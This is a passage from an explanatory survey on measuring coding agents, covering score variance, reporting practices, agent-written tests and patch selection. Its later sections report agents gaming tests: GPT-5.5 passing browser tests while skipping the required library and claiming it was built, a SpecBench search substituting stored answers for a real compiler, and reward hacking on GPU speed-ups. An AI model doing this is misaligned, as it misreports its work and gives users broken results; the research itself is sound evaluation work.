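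Scores can differ widely depending on how repeated attempts are counted. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Mistral's Devstral 2 ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Its pass@1 was 63.5% and its pass@5 was 76.2%, but the chance that all five attempts would pass, written pass^5, was 49.1%. For somebody who delegates routine work and can't check every result, pass^5 may be the more useful figure.

SWE-rebench's website lists misleading practices on SWE-bench, including reporting pass@N as pass@1 and using information from the final tests. A system may fairly make several attempts and submit one if it chooses without using the hidden tests, but its report should state the number of attempts and their total cost.

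Reruns need a rule as well. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 scaffold comparison, the builders reran an attempt once if it timed out or the infrastructure killed it, unless it had already passed. They applied this rule to every combination of model and scaffold, so the comparison is fair, but each score may be slightly higher than with a strict single attempt.

### How much of a score is luck

If an agent attempts n tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is about

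1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/500) = 0.044, or plus or minus 4.4 points. The margin narrows near the top of the scale. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, both run in mini-SWE-agent. The margin at 97% is about 1.5 points, and the gap between the two models is only four tasks, so their order is weak evidence that one is better.

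The formula accounts for chance in both which tasks are in the benchmark and how each attempt goes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between attempts alone by running twelve configurations ten times each on the same 500 tasks. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero did not eliminate the variation.

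A model was run twice at temperature zero on the same task, which was to make a Django class easier to loop over. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, it then searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

With typical variation between runs, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement, and about 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

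Repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a reanalysis of results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has only 89 tasks, found that 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have made the confidence intervals half as wide as they should be.

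A paired comparison measures the difference between two agents more precisely with the same tasks. It uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails, because the rest don't help to separate them. If, out of n tasks, one agent alone solves b and the other alone solves c, the difference in their solve rates is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(b + c)/n.

In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* scaffold study, Kimi K3 solved six tasks only with the Pi scaffold and 17 only with OpenCode. OpenCode therefore led by 11 of 642 tasks, or 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would raise the margin to about 1.9 points, and the difference would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The study made nine such comparisons, so this difference could still be due to chance. Outsiders can make paired comparisons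 like this one only if both evaluators publish their results for each task.

### What a score report should state

There is no settled standard for reporting these scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for public comments on draft US guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A reader would need at least the following to interpret a score:

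- the benchmark's version, and how many tasks the evaluator ran or left out
- the exact model, its effort setting and the company hosting it
- the scaffold and its version, the prompt and the tools
- the limits on time, tokens and calls, and what happens when an agent reaches them
- the machine's processors and memory, internet access, and which tests the agent could run
- where the grader ran, and how it counted errors
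- the number of attempts, the rule for reruns, and who chose among several patches
- the margin of error, the result for each task, and the cost

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* comes close to this. It gives the time limit, the network rules and the grading procedure. For Claude Opus 5's top score of 99.4% (95% interval 98.4% to 99.8%), it also gives the effort setting ("xhigh") and the scaffold's version (Claude Code 2.1.278, with web tools turned off). It reports that the Claude Code runs cost an average of $2.90 per task.

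The benchmark's version matters because repairs can change every score. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that fixing 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show which old results still count. A change in the first number means evaluators must rerun the agents, a change in the second means they only need to regrade the saved work, and a change in the third means they can keep the old scores.

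Combined rankings have the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding products. Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule for benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did about leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

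Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks as well. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the tasks are or how they were checked. OpenAI's public audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also fall short of the proposal, because they describe the flaws but don't label the individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't use them to recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks excluded.

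## How agents check their own work, and how good their checks are

Before the hidden tests run, an agent has usually tested its own patch, and the results decide whether it submits or keeps working. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, describe a scaffold from Fujitsu that splits this routine into explicit phases. On Django's newline task, an agent following them would:

1. reproduce the fault, by giving a validator "joe" plus a newline and seeing that it accepts the name
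2. turn that script into a test that fails on the current code
3. find the code responsible, which is the pattern in each validator
4. find existing tests that pass now and should keep passing, such as the password tests
5. edit the patterns
6. run the new test and the existing ones, and go back to editing if any of them fail
7. write a report and submit the patch

With Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, this scaffold left 126 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks unsolved. In 115 of them, the patch applied cleanly but failed the hidden tests for the requested change. Only six failed because the patch broke existing behaviour. One likely reason for this difference is that each project's own tests cover only the old behaviour.

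Most scaffolds prescribe much less checking. One line of mini-SWE-agent's default prompt recommends testing edge cases, and the model decides what else to check.

### Writing tests and solving tasks

Models given this freedom differ enormously in how often they write tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Sun and colleagues analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of the runs, six models each attempted all 500 tasks with mini-SWE-agent's usual prompt:

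| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks on which it wrote a test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it came close to the top and solved far more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always wrote one. A stronger model may need tests less, so this comparison doesn't show that tests are useless. But within one model, writing tests also did little to predict success. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files on 97.5% of the tasks it solved and 97.8% of those it didn't.

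Agents ran their new test files an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. Task difficulty probably explains the difference, since agents need more attempts on hard tasks and also fail them more often.

To get the 2.4% for GPT-5.2, Chen and colleagues counted only Python files with names that look like tests, such as `test_validators.py`. They didn't count checks typed straight into the command line or runs of the project's existing tests, so GPT-5.2 may still have tested its work on the other tasks.

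Many of the files that did count are not tests in the usual sense. An assertion states a condition and fails if it is false, whereas a print statement only shows a value:

```python
print(is_valid("joe\n"))
assert is_valid("joe\n") == False
```

The five models other than GPT-5.2 wrote 44,196 print statements that showed a runtime value, about five times as many as their 8,796 assertions. Most of the prints showed results, intermediate values or fields of an object. Printing is a sensible way to find out what unfamiliar code does, but it catches an error only if the model identifies the value as wrong, and it leaves no expected result for others to inspect.

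The other 2,000 runs tested what happens when the prompt changes. Two models that had written fewer test files received an instruction to write at least one, and two that had written many received an instruction to write none:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved | 95% interval for the change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points | +9.0% |
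| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved is statistically significant, but Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as many tokens without new test files. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks as before, though it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Ordinary variation between runs could account for much of this difference, even with the same prompt.

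The experiment compares writing more new test files with writing fewer. Agents in every condition could still run the project's own tests and try things on the command line, so the result doesn't show that agents can stop testing. Agents also didn't always follow the instructions. Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote test files on 151 of the 500 tasks after being told not to, which would shrink any effect. Each condition had one run per task, and for three of the models the two conditions used different releases of the scaffold.

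The intervals also allow for a drop of six points, which would matter to anybody choosing an agent. Both models told not to write tests solved fewer tasks. Together they lost 113 tasks and gained 91, a net drop of 2.2 points. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, so the drop could be chance or a real loss of up to five points. A team that wants to halve its token bill might accept that risk. The models are also a year old, and SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small fixes in projects that already have plenty of tests, where new ones should matter least.

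### A trial of test-driven development

Test-driven development, or TDD, is a stricter routine that many programmers recommend. The programmer writes one failing test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code, and repeats. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, reports a small trial that tested whether agents benefit from following this routine on their own.

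Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several small programs from scratch, with and without instructions to use test-driven development (TDD). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the solutions without being told which instructions had produced them, and usually ranked those written without TDD higher. After a change to the TDD prompt, one TDD solution came first, but another from the identical prompt came last. The mutation score, which is the share of planted bugs that the tests caught, didn't clearly differ with and without TDD. TDD used 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, though many of these were cheap rereadings of earlier text.

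The trial had only five batches, and the three medium-sized ones partly reused the same solutions. It also had no hidden tests, so the rankings depend on Opus 4.8's subjective judgment. The trial is weak evidence against test-driven development (TDD) for agents, but it clearly shows how a test written first can fail to check anything. Some tests reran the program's own code to get the "expected" answer, so they compared the code with itself.

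In another TDD solution, the program added a headcount to a dollar total, and the agent had written a test that required this wrong total.

The article argues that part of TDD's value depends on a person. Seeing a new test fail before writing the code is supposed to prove that the test can detect the missing behaviour. But the test may fail for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelled name, so a person has to check why it failed. Some of the agents in the trial skipped this step, or wrote so much code in advance that the next test passed immediately.

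### Why a pass on one's own tests is weak evidence

The headcount bug shows the main weakness of self-written tests. An agent that misreads the task and includes headcounts in the total will write a test based on the same misreading, so the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

Such a test is still good at catching slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended. If the agent had meant to leave out headcounts but forgotten, a test would have exposed the mistake at once. A misreading is different because the code does what the agent intended, but the agent misunderstood what was wanted.

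How much a pass is worth depends mainly on how often wrong patches pass. Suppose that 80% of an agent's patches are right, and that right patches pass its tests 98% of the time. If wrong patches pass 90% of the time, then Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing patch is right:

(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.784 / 0.964 = 81%

The pass has raised confidence by a single point. If wrong patches pass only 30% of the time, the result is

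0.784 / (0.784 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.784 / 0.844 = 93%

A patch that passes every test can still be wrong, and this is more likely when the tests are weak. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 patches are wrong. The weaker tests miss 18 of these, and the stronger tests miss 6.

A failure is more informative than a pass. With the weaker tests, a patch that fails has only a 44% chance of being right, down from 80%, so the agent has good reason to recheck it. Self-written tests can therefore be worth running to find bugs, even when passing them proves little.

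More tests help only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose a second test also lets through 30% of wrong patches, independently of the first. Passing both would raise confidence that the patch is correct to about 98%. If the second test is instead based on the same misreading and passes whenever the first one does, confidence stays at 93%, even with twenty such tests.

Passing tests are also weaker evidence of a fix when an agent keeps editing until they pass, because the agent may have satisfied the tests without fixing the bug. It can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats iterative feedback, access to the tests, and exposure to them in training as factors that can affect how independent a validation is.

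### Grading the tests that agents write

Researchers can measure how good an agent's tests are if they have the reference patch. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts SWE-bench to do this. The agent gets the issue and the original code, and has to submit tests instead of a fix. It succeeds if it writes at least one fail-to-pass test and none of its tests fail with the reference patch. The benchmark uses 1,983 SWE-bench tasks, after excluding 311 whose own tests were unreliable.

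Agents built to fix bugs were better at writing tests that reproduce bugs than systems built to write tests. But agents were no more likely to fix a particular bug when they had written a successful test for it, so reproducing a bug and fixing it seem to be partly separate skills.

The best results under this rule are now high. *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) reached 86.4% on SWT-Bench Verified, a 433-task version of SWT-Bench, using several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that tested one another's work.

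*TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) applies a similar rule to Java projects. In 746 of its tasks, agents write new tests after a code change, and in 509 they repair old tests that the change broke. The best agents succeeded on 77.5% of the first kind and 74.6% of the second. Between 17% and 20% of the new tests also passed on the old code, so they didn't check what had changed. The tests that passed on the new code caught only 55% to 57% of planted bugs.

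Unlike an agent fixing a bug, these agents could see a finished code change that the project's developers had already accepted. They could run the new code and record its behavior as the expected result. An agent that did the same with its own unreliable patch would record any mistakes as expected results too. The 77.5% is therefore better evidence of how well agents document a correct change than of how well they judge a doubtful one.

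The rule can also count a flawed test as a success, because it uses only one correct solution. On the newline task, a test could check whether the validator's pattern contains the characters `\Z`. This test would fail on the old code and pass with Django's fix, so it would count as a success. But it would also reject a correct fix that used another method, and accept the multi-line patch that allows a newline at the start of a name.

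Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured this gap by running each set of tests on many patches. They collected 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 tasks, or about 45 correct and 89 incorrect ones per task, using the official hidden tests to decide which were which. The agents then wrote tests from the issues:

| Model | Tests fit the reference patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors on the task |
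|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected most of the incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. If every run gave a clear pass or fail, then by the earlier calculation, a pass would raise the chance that a patch is correct from 80% to about 95%. After a failure, the chance would still be 69%, so an agent that trusted these tests would often try to fix code that already worked.

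The 95% figure is too high for an agent judging its own work, because the patches in this experiment came from many different agents. An agent's own wrong patches tend to come from the same misreadings as its tests, so they should pass those tests more often than other agents' wrong patches.

The scores in the last column are very low partly because the bar is very high. The tests have to fit the reference patch and correctly judge all the patches for a task, about 130 on average. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks on which models could easily write a fitting test. Some of the errors are also debatable. One task is to make Caddy, a web server, accept several network addresses in a global setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't require. The issue mentions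 neither point, so the model had to guess, and its guesses differed from the original developers' choices.

Better test writing may also help agents fix bugs. Lu and colleagues took a small model already trained on bug fixing and trained it further on examples of good test writing. Its average score rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 55.1% to 63.3% on a version with other programming languages. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison model didn't get an equal amount of training on other data. In the prompt experiment, by contrast, telling GPT-5.2 to write test files brought no gain. Success may depend on how well a model tests, which an instruction to write more tests doesn't change.

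### Choosing among several patches

To benefit from a high pass@k, an agent has to pick one patch from several attempts, and it can use tests to do so.

Mündler and colleagues reported that they more than doubled the share of correct patches from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, by keeping only patches that passed a test the agent had written. The test also had to have failed before the fix. The share can only double when fewer than half of the patches are correct to begin with, and the filter can also throw away good patches. Choosing well is harder when most patches are already good.

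Bahrami and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task. Each run produced a patch, tests for the reported bug, and tests for existing behaviour. They then ran every run's tests on every run's patch, and gave patch i the score

score(i) = average over all runs j of (0.3 × Bᵢⱼ + 0.7 × Rᵢⱼ)

Bᵢⱼ is the share of run j's bug tests that patch i passes, and Rᵢⱼ is the same share for run j's tests of existing behaviour. The tests of existing behaviour count for more because Bahrami and colleagues considered the agent's bug tests less reliable and silent breakage more harmful. The choice did not depend on the hidden tests.

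| Method of choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One run, no choice (average) | 338.6 (67.7%) |
| Each patch's score on its own run's tests (estimate) | 346 (69.2%) |
| First patch in order of size, no tests | 362 (72.4%) |
| Each patch's score on all runs' tests | 376 (75.2%) |
| A perfect choice every time | 408 (81.6%) |

Picking the best of the eight runs' patches for each task would solve about 69 more tasks than the average single run. Choosing by each patch's score on its own run's tests added only about seven, fewer than a rule that used no tests. Choosing by each patch's score on all eight runs' tests added about 37. All eight runs used the same model, so the larger gain came from checking each patch against other readings of the issue, not from a better test writer.

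On 304 of the 495 tasks in the comparison, at least two different patches tied for the best test score, and the system submitted the shortest. A test can't help choose among candidate patches if they all pass it or all fail it, so *TestGRAD* (2026) keeps revising the tests until there is at least one that some candidates pass and others fail. But if that test expects the wrong result, it will favor the wrong patches.

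Agents can also use one another's results to improve their work. Gokul and colleagues' system runs four copies of a model, each of which writes a test and a patch. The system runs every test on every patch, gives each copy the results for its own test and patch, and lets the copies revise their work, for up to three rounds. When an agent's test fails on its own patch, either could be wrong. If the test also fails on all the other agents' patches, the test is more likely to be wrong than the patch.

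This helped a good deal with writing tests, raising the success rate from 77.4% to 84.4%, and to 86.4% when the system chose the test that most patches passed. For fixing bugs, the rate rose only from 57.8% to 59.8%, at about twelve times the cost of a single agent. An agent with reliable tests may still not find a correct fix.

Gokul and colleagues also compared this method with one in which each copy saw only its own results. After three rounds, the rates were 66.7% and 63.1%, respectively. The difference amounts to one or two of the 42 tasks in a single run, which is weak support by itself, though it agrees with the result from Fujitsu. They also warn that if all the copies overlook the same kind of bug, their tests will agree and the bug will remain.

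### Where the expected result comes from

A test has two parts, an input and an expected result. Models are good at inventing awkward inputs, and any input is valid if the program ought to handle it. The expected result determines whether the code counts as correct. A test's independence from a patch therefore depends less on who wrote the test than on how much its expected result relies on the reasoning behind the patch.

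| Source of the expected result | Mistakes that the test can expose |
|---|---|
| The submitted code itself | None now, only later changes |
| The agent's own reading of the request | Slips |
| Another run's reading of the request | Slips, and misreadings that the runs don't share |
| The project before the change | Damage to existing behaviour |
| A reference patch | Slips and misreadings, unless the developers made the same mistake |

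In *SWEPatchTest*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests from the issue alone, and on about 41% of the tasks its tests didn't fit the reference patch. Without that patch, it could have confirmed that a test failed on the old code, but not that the test would pass on correct code, because its only candidate for correct code would have been its own patch.

*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large changes to large systems, used the same model, along with Claude Opus 4.8, to strengthen its hidden tests. It first made faulty variants of the reference solution. When the existing tests failed to catch a variant, the models wrote new tests that the reference solution passed and the variant failed. Each new test had to check an outcome that the written proposal specified. Running a test against the reference solution immediately reveals a wrong expected result. TestJack also relies on a reference solution when it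 audits submissions that have passed. An auditor's model can therefore write sound tests for a task even if the same model could not have known they were sound without the reference solution.

Training can also use a reference solution. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) trains a model to write tests that break faulty programs. The model gets no reward for a test unless the test's expected output matches the reference solution's. Without that condition, it could earn rewards by making up wrong expected outputs that programs would then fail to match.

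Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tested how well agents can expose faulty programs when humans supply the expected results. They used programming contests, where a site's hidden tests accept or reject each submitted program. An agent saw a problem and one correct human solution, then wrote inputs designed to make other programs fail, without seeing those programs or the site's tests. A vote among eight accepted human solutions determined the expected output for each input. Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that the site had accepted.

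The same experiment shows why a vote among models is a poor substitute. On a second set of problems, Xie and colleagues ran human solutions and many model-written programs on 1,795 inputs and compared their answers. For 15 of those inputs, several models made the same mistake, and their wrong answer outvoted the correct human one. That is a small share, but a second opinion would have been most useful in those cases.

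Human solutions aren't infallible either. The eight-solution vote marked 125 programs wrong that a larger vote, among up to 80 accepted solutions, later marked correct. Of these, 123 came from a single problem. A contest problem can have hundreds of accepted solutions to compare, but a repository task usually has one reference patch, which includes incidental choices such as internal names. *LoLBench* therefore rejected any generated test that depended on such names.

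An agent working on a new request has no reference patch, but it can often find some expected results outside its own reasoning. Some come from the project's existing tests, and others from examples in the request, such as the trailing newline in Grosse's issue. If the agent writes a test from that example, the expected result still comes from Grosse.

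## Giving agents the external tests while they work

An agent that misreads a request can build the same mistake into the tests it writes. Letting it run the benchmark's tests before it submits removes that problem, because somebody else has already decided the expected results. But the final score then no longer measures how well the agent works without those tests, and an agent that works until they pass may neglect whatever they don't cover. Benchmark builders have to choose between giving the agent this feedback and measuring its work without it, or find a design that gives feedback and still measures something independent of it.

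### How much the tests help

Access to good tests can raise scores a great deal. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, built a scaffold around failing tests. One model reads them and proposes a patch, another examines each remaining failure with a debugger and reports the cause, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 in this scaffold solved 94.3% of the tasks when it had the developers' tests. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests from the issue instead, it solved 68.0%. (The scaffold couldn't run 45 of the 500 tasks.)

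Part of that 26-point gain comes from information that the issue should have contained, rather than from better debugging. In the pylint task, an agent that can read the tests learns the name `get_annotation` from the import line. Visible tests therefore prevent many of the false rejections that hidden tests cause. The 94.3% only measures how often patches passed the tests that the scaffold was working to pass. Three programmers read the patches and logs of 800 runs on two versions of SWE-bench and found seven in which the agent had cheated the tests, but nobody ran a second set of tests to look for ordinary mistakes.

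Han and colleagues conclude that writing valid tests is now harder for these systems than fixing the code. As evidence, they report that the scaffold solved 93.3% of the tasks on which all the tests it wrote were valid. Those were probably the easier tasks, so the figure supports their conclusion less than it seems to.

Agents also differ in how well they use a failing test. On SWE-bench Lite, three older systems solved fewer than half of the tasks even when given the tests, while TDFlow solved 88.8%. All four used GPT-4.1. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate measure of this ability. Seq@K is the chance that a model solves a task within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure, whereas pass@k assumes attempts without feedback. On 40 short programming exercises, the gap between the best and worst of four models was 10.8 points with five independent attempts,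 and 51.7 points when the models saw details of the failed tests between the five attempts.

A score with visible tests therefore differs from a score with hidden ones in more than leniency. It also depends on what the agent sees after a failure. A bare "fail" reveals little, but raw test output can include the expected answer. Shao and colleagues list feedback that reveals the target as one way a score can overstate an ability.

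### One data table, rebuilt eighteen times

An agent can also pass nearly every visible test without delivering what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study from June 2026, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz had agents rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components. The table lets users sort and select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The original is about 5,800 lines long and uses React, and the agents had to write an equivalent in Angular, another toolkit for building web interfaces. The original code served as the specification, so the agents did not have to interpret a vague issue.

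The agents had to write a library, which is code that other programmers can use in their own applications. The instructions specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out monolithic demos.

The 222 tests operate a web browser. For example, they click a column header and check that the rows change order. A library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the tests need a demonstration program that uses it. In a good solution, this demo contains little code of its own and calls the library to sort or resize things. The React original passes all 222 tests.

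Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions:

- Own checks only. The prompt told the agent to build and test its work, and to stop when it believed the work was complete and correct.
- Tests with a warning. The agent could run the 222 tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
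- Tests without the warning. The prompt told the agent to verify its work with the tests, and to stop when they passed and it had covered what the task required.

| Model | Condition | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts with the library unused or missing, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Own checks only | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
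| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Own checks only | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests with a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

With only their own checks, the agents delivered real libraries that passed between 67% and 85% of the external tests. The agents had written unit tests for individual functions, and these tests don't exercise clicks, dragging or keystrokes. In one run, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and it missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

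With the tests available, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. The last column of the table comes from an audit of the delivered code. For each of four parts (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation), Ma and colleagues looked for the library code that tracks the current state, such as which rows the user has selected, and checked whether the demo called it. In seven of the twelve runs, the demo did at least one of these jobs itself. Of the 48 parts across the twelve runs, twelve had library code that the demo never used, and eight had no working library code.

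To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled library code and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's column-resizing method with one that does nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because they had never used the library. The same change to a Claude run with the same score made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling each of the twelve parts the audit had found unused caused no test failures, while disabling each of the three working parts tried for comparison did. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

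In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 wrote everything in one 1,758-line file, with no library. The code passed 221 tests, and in its final message GPT-5.5 listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" as implemented. A customer who relied on the score and that message would have discovered the missing library only when another programmer tried to reuse the table.

The Claude runs also differed in smaller ways. In all three runs without the external tests, Claude's output included unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package. In the six runs with the external tests, it included neither, even where the demo used the library properly. Those six runs took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes for the other three, and Claude ran the external tests 35 to 114 times in each.

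The score of 161 came from a GPT-5.5 run in which the agent had the tests but never ran them. It opened the test program's help text once, built a library, reviewed it, and finished in about nine minutes. Its score was in the same range as those of the runs without tests, and the audit found nothing wrong. Ma and colleagues argue from this that the problem comes from relying on the tests, not merely having them. But one run is too little evidence to establish that, and in this one the agent built no demo, so the library was the only place it could put the behaviour.

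The same objection applies to the main comparison. None of the six agents without the tests delivered a demo that the tests could operate, so the researchers wrote one for each library. (Correcting a mistake in one of these demos lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.) An agent with the tests had to build its own demo before it could use them, which gave it a tempting place to put code outside the library. Requiring a demo in every condition would show how much of the effect comes from the tests.

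Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, since a correct library passes every test. They say the agents aren't disposed to validate their work, unprompted, the way its users would. A simpler description is that the task included a reusable library and the tests didn't check for one. A test that loaded the library into a second, independent program would have caught the failures. Still, the instructions explicitly required a library, so incomplete tests don't excuse the agents.

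The experiment shows that this can happen, but it covered only two models, one product and one task, with three runs per condition, so it gives little evidence of how often. Claude failed the audit in two of the three runs without the warning in the prompt and in none of the runs with it. Warnings may therefore help some models, but the two prompts also differed in several other ways.

### Visible tests of features, hidden tests of combinations

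SpecBench, a benchmark from May 2026, covers more ground. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from a specification. The smallest is a parser for JSON files, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, and the builders intended them to add no requirements beyond the specification. The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two results:

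gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test asks for all three in one query. One submission passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each operation, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had produced. (This task has only eleven hidden tests, so each one moves the score by nine points.)

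The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the hidden scores clearly distinguished them. Smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one result in ten exceeds, rose by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though this describes the worst results rather than typical ones. The R-squared of the fit is 0.21, meaning size accounts for about a fifth of the variation and would poorly predict the gap on a particular project. Larger programs also have more features that must work together, which could produce this trend even if agents treat the tests the same way at every size.

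Giving an agent more time to search for a solution doesn't reliably help. Several of the scaffolds tried on SpecBench produce many versions of a program and keep the one with the best score on the visible tests. If features can pass those tests without working together, more searching can leave the gap between visible and hidden scores unchanged or widen it. On a task to write a C compiler, one search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then replaced it with a program that had stored the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate shortcuts like this were rare. Overlooked edge cases and features that didn't work together were much more common.

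An earlier study by SpecBench's builders found a similar pattern when agents sped up GPU routines. The agent saw how fast a routine ran on its own, while the hidden measure was how fast an entire model trained with it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 points after ten steps to 57.8 after a hundred. The study also tested having the model review its own history for signs of gaming whenever it reached a new best score. With this review, the share of cases where the visible measure improved but the hidden one did not fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a second set of optimisation problems it rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

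Showing the agent some tests of combined features as well reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but widened it by 25 points in the compiler task and barely changed it on several others. The database agents had presumably only needed to learn that their features didn't work together. For the compiler, the builders suggest that the agent couldn't reconcile the extra tests' conflicting requirements for closely connected code.

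### What a gap can mean

SpecBench calls the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to represent. The compiler with stored answers clearly fits that definition. The database is harder to classify, because an honest agent that did its best on every feature but failed to connect them would leave the same gap. The user gets a broken database either way, but someone trying to improve the agent needs to know whether to discourage shortcuts or teach it better software design.

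Some gap would appear even if the agent had never seen a test. Suppose that each feature of a program works in 95% of the situations that tests might try, and that failures are independent. Tests of single features would then pass 95% of the time. Tests that need four features at once would pass

0.95⁴ = 81%

of the time, which gives a gap of 14 points with no gaming and no trouble connecting the features.

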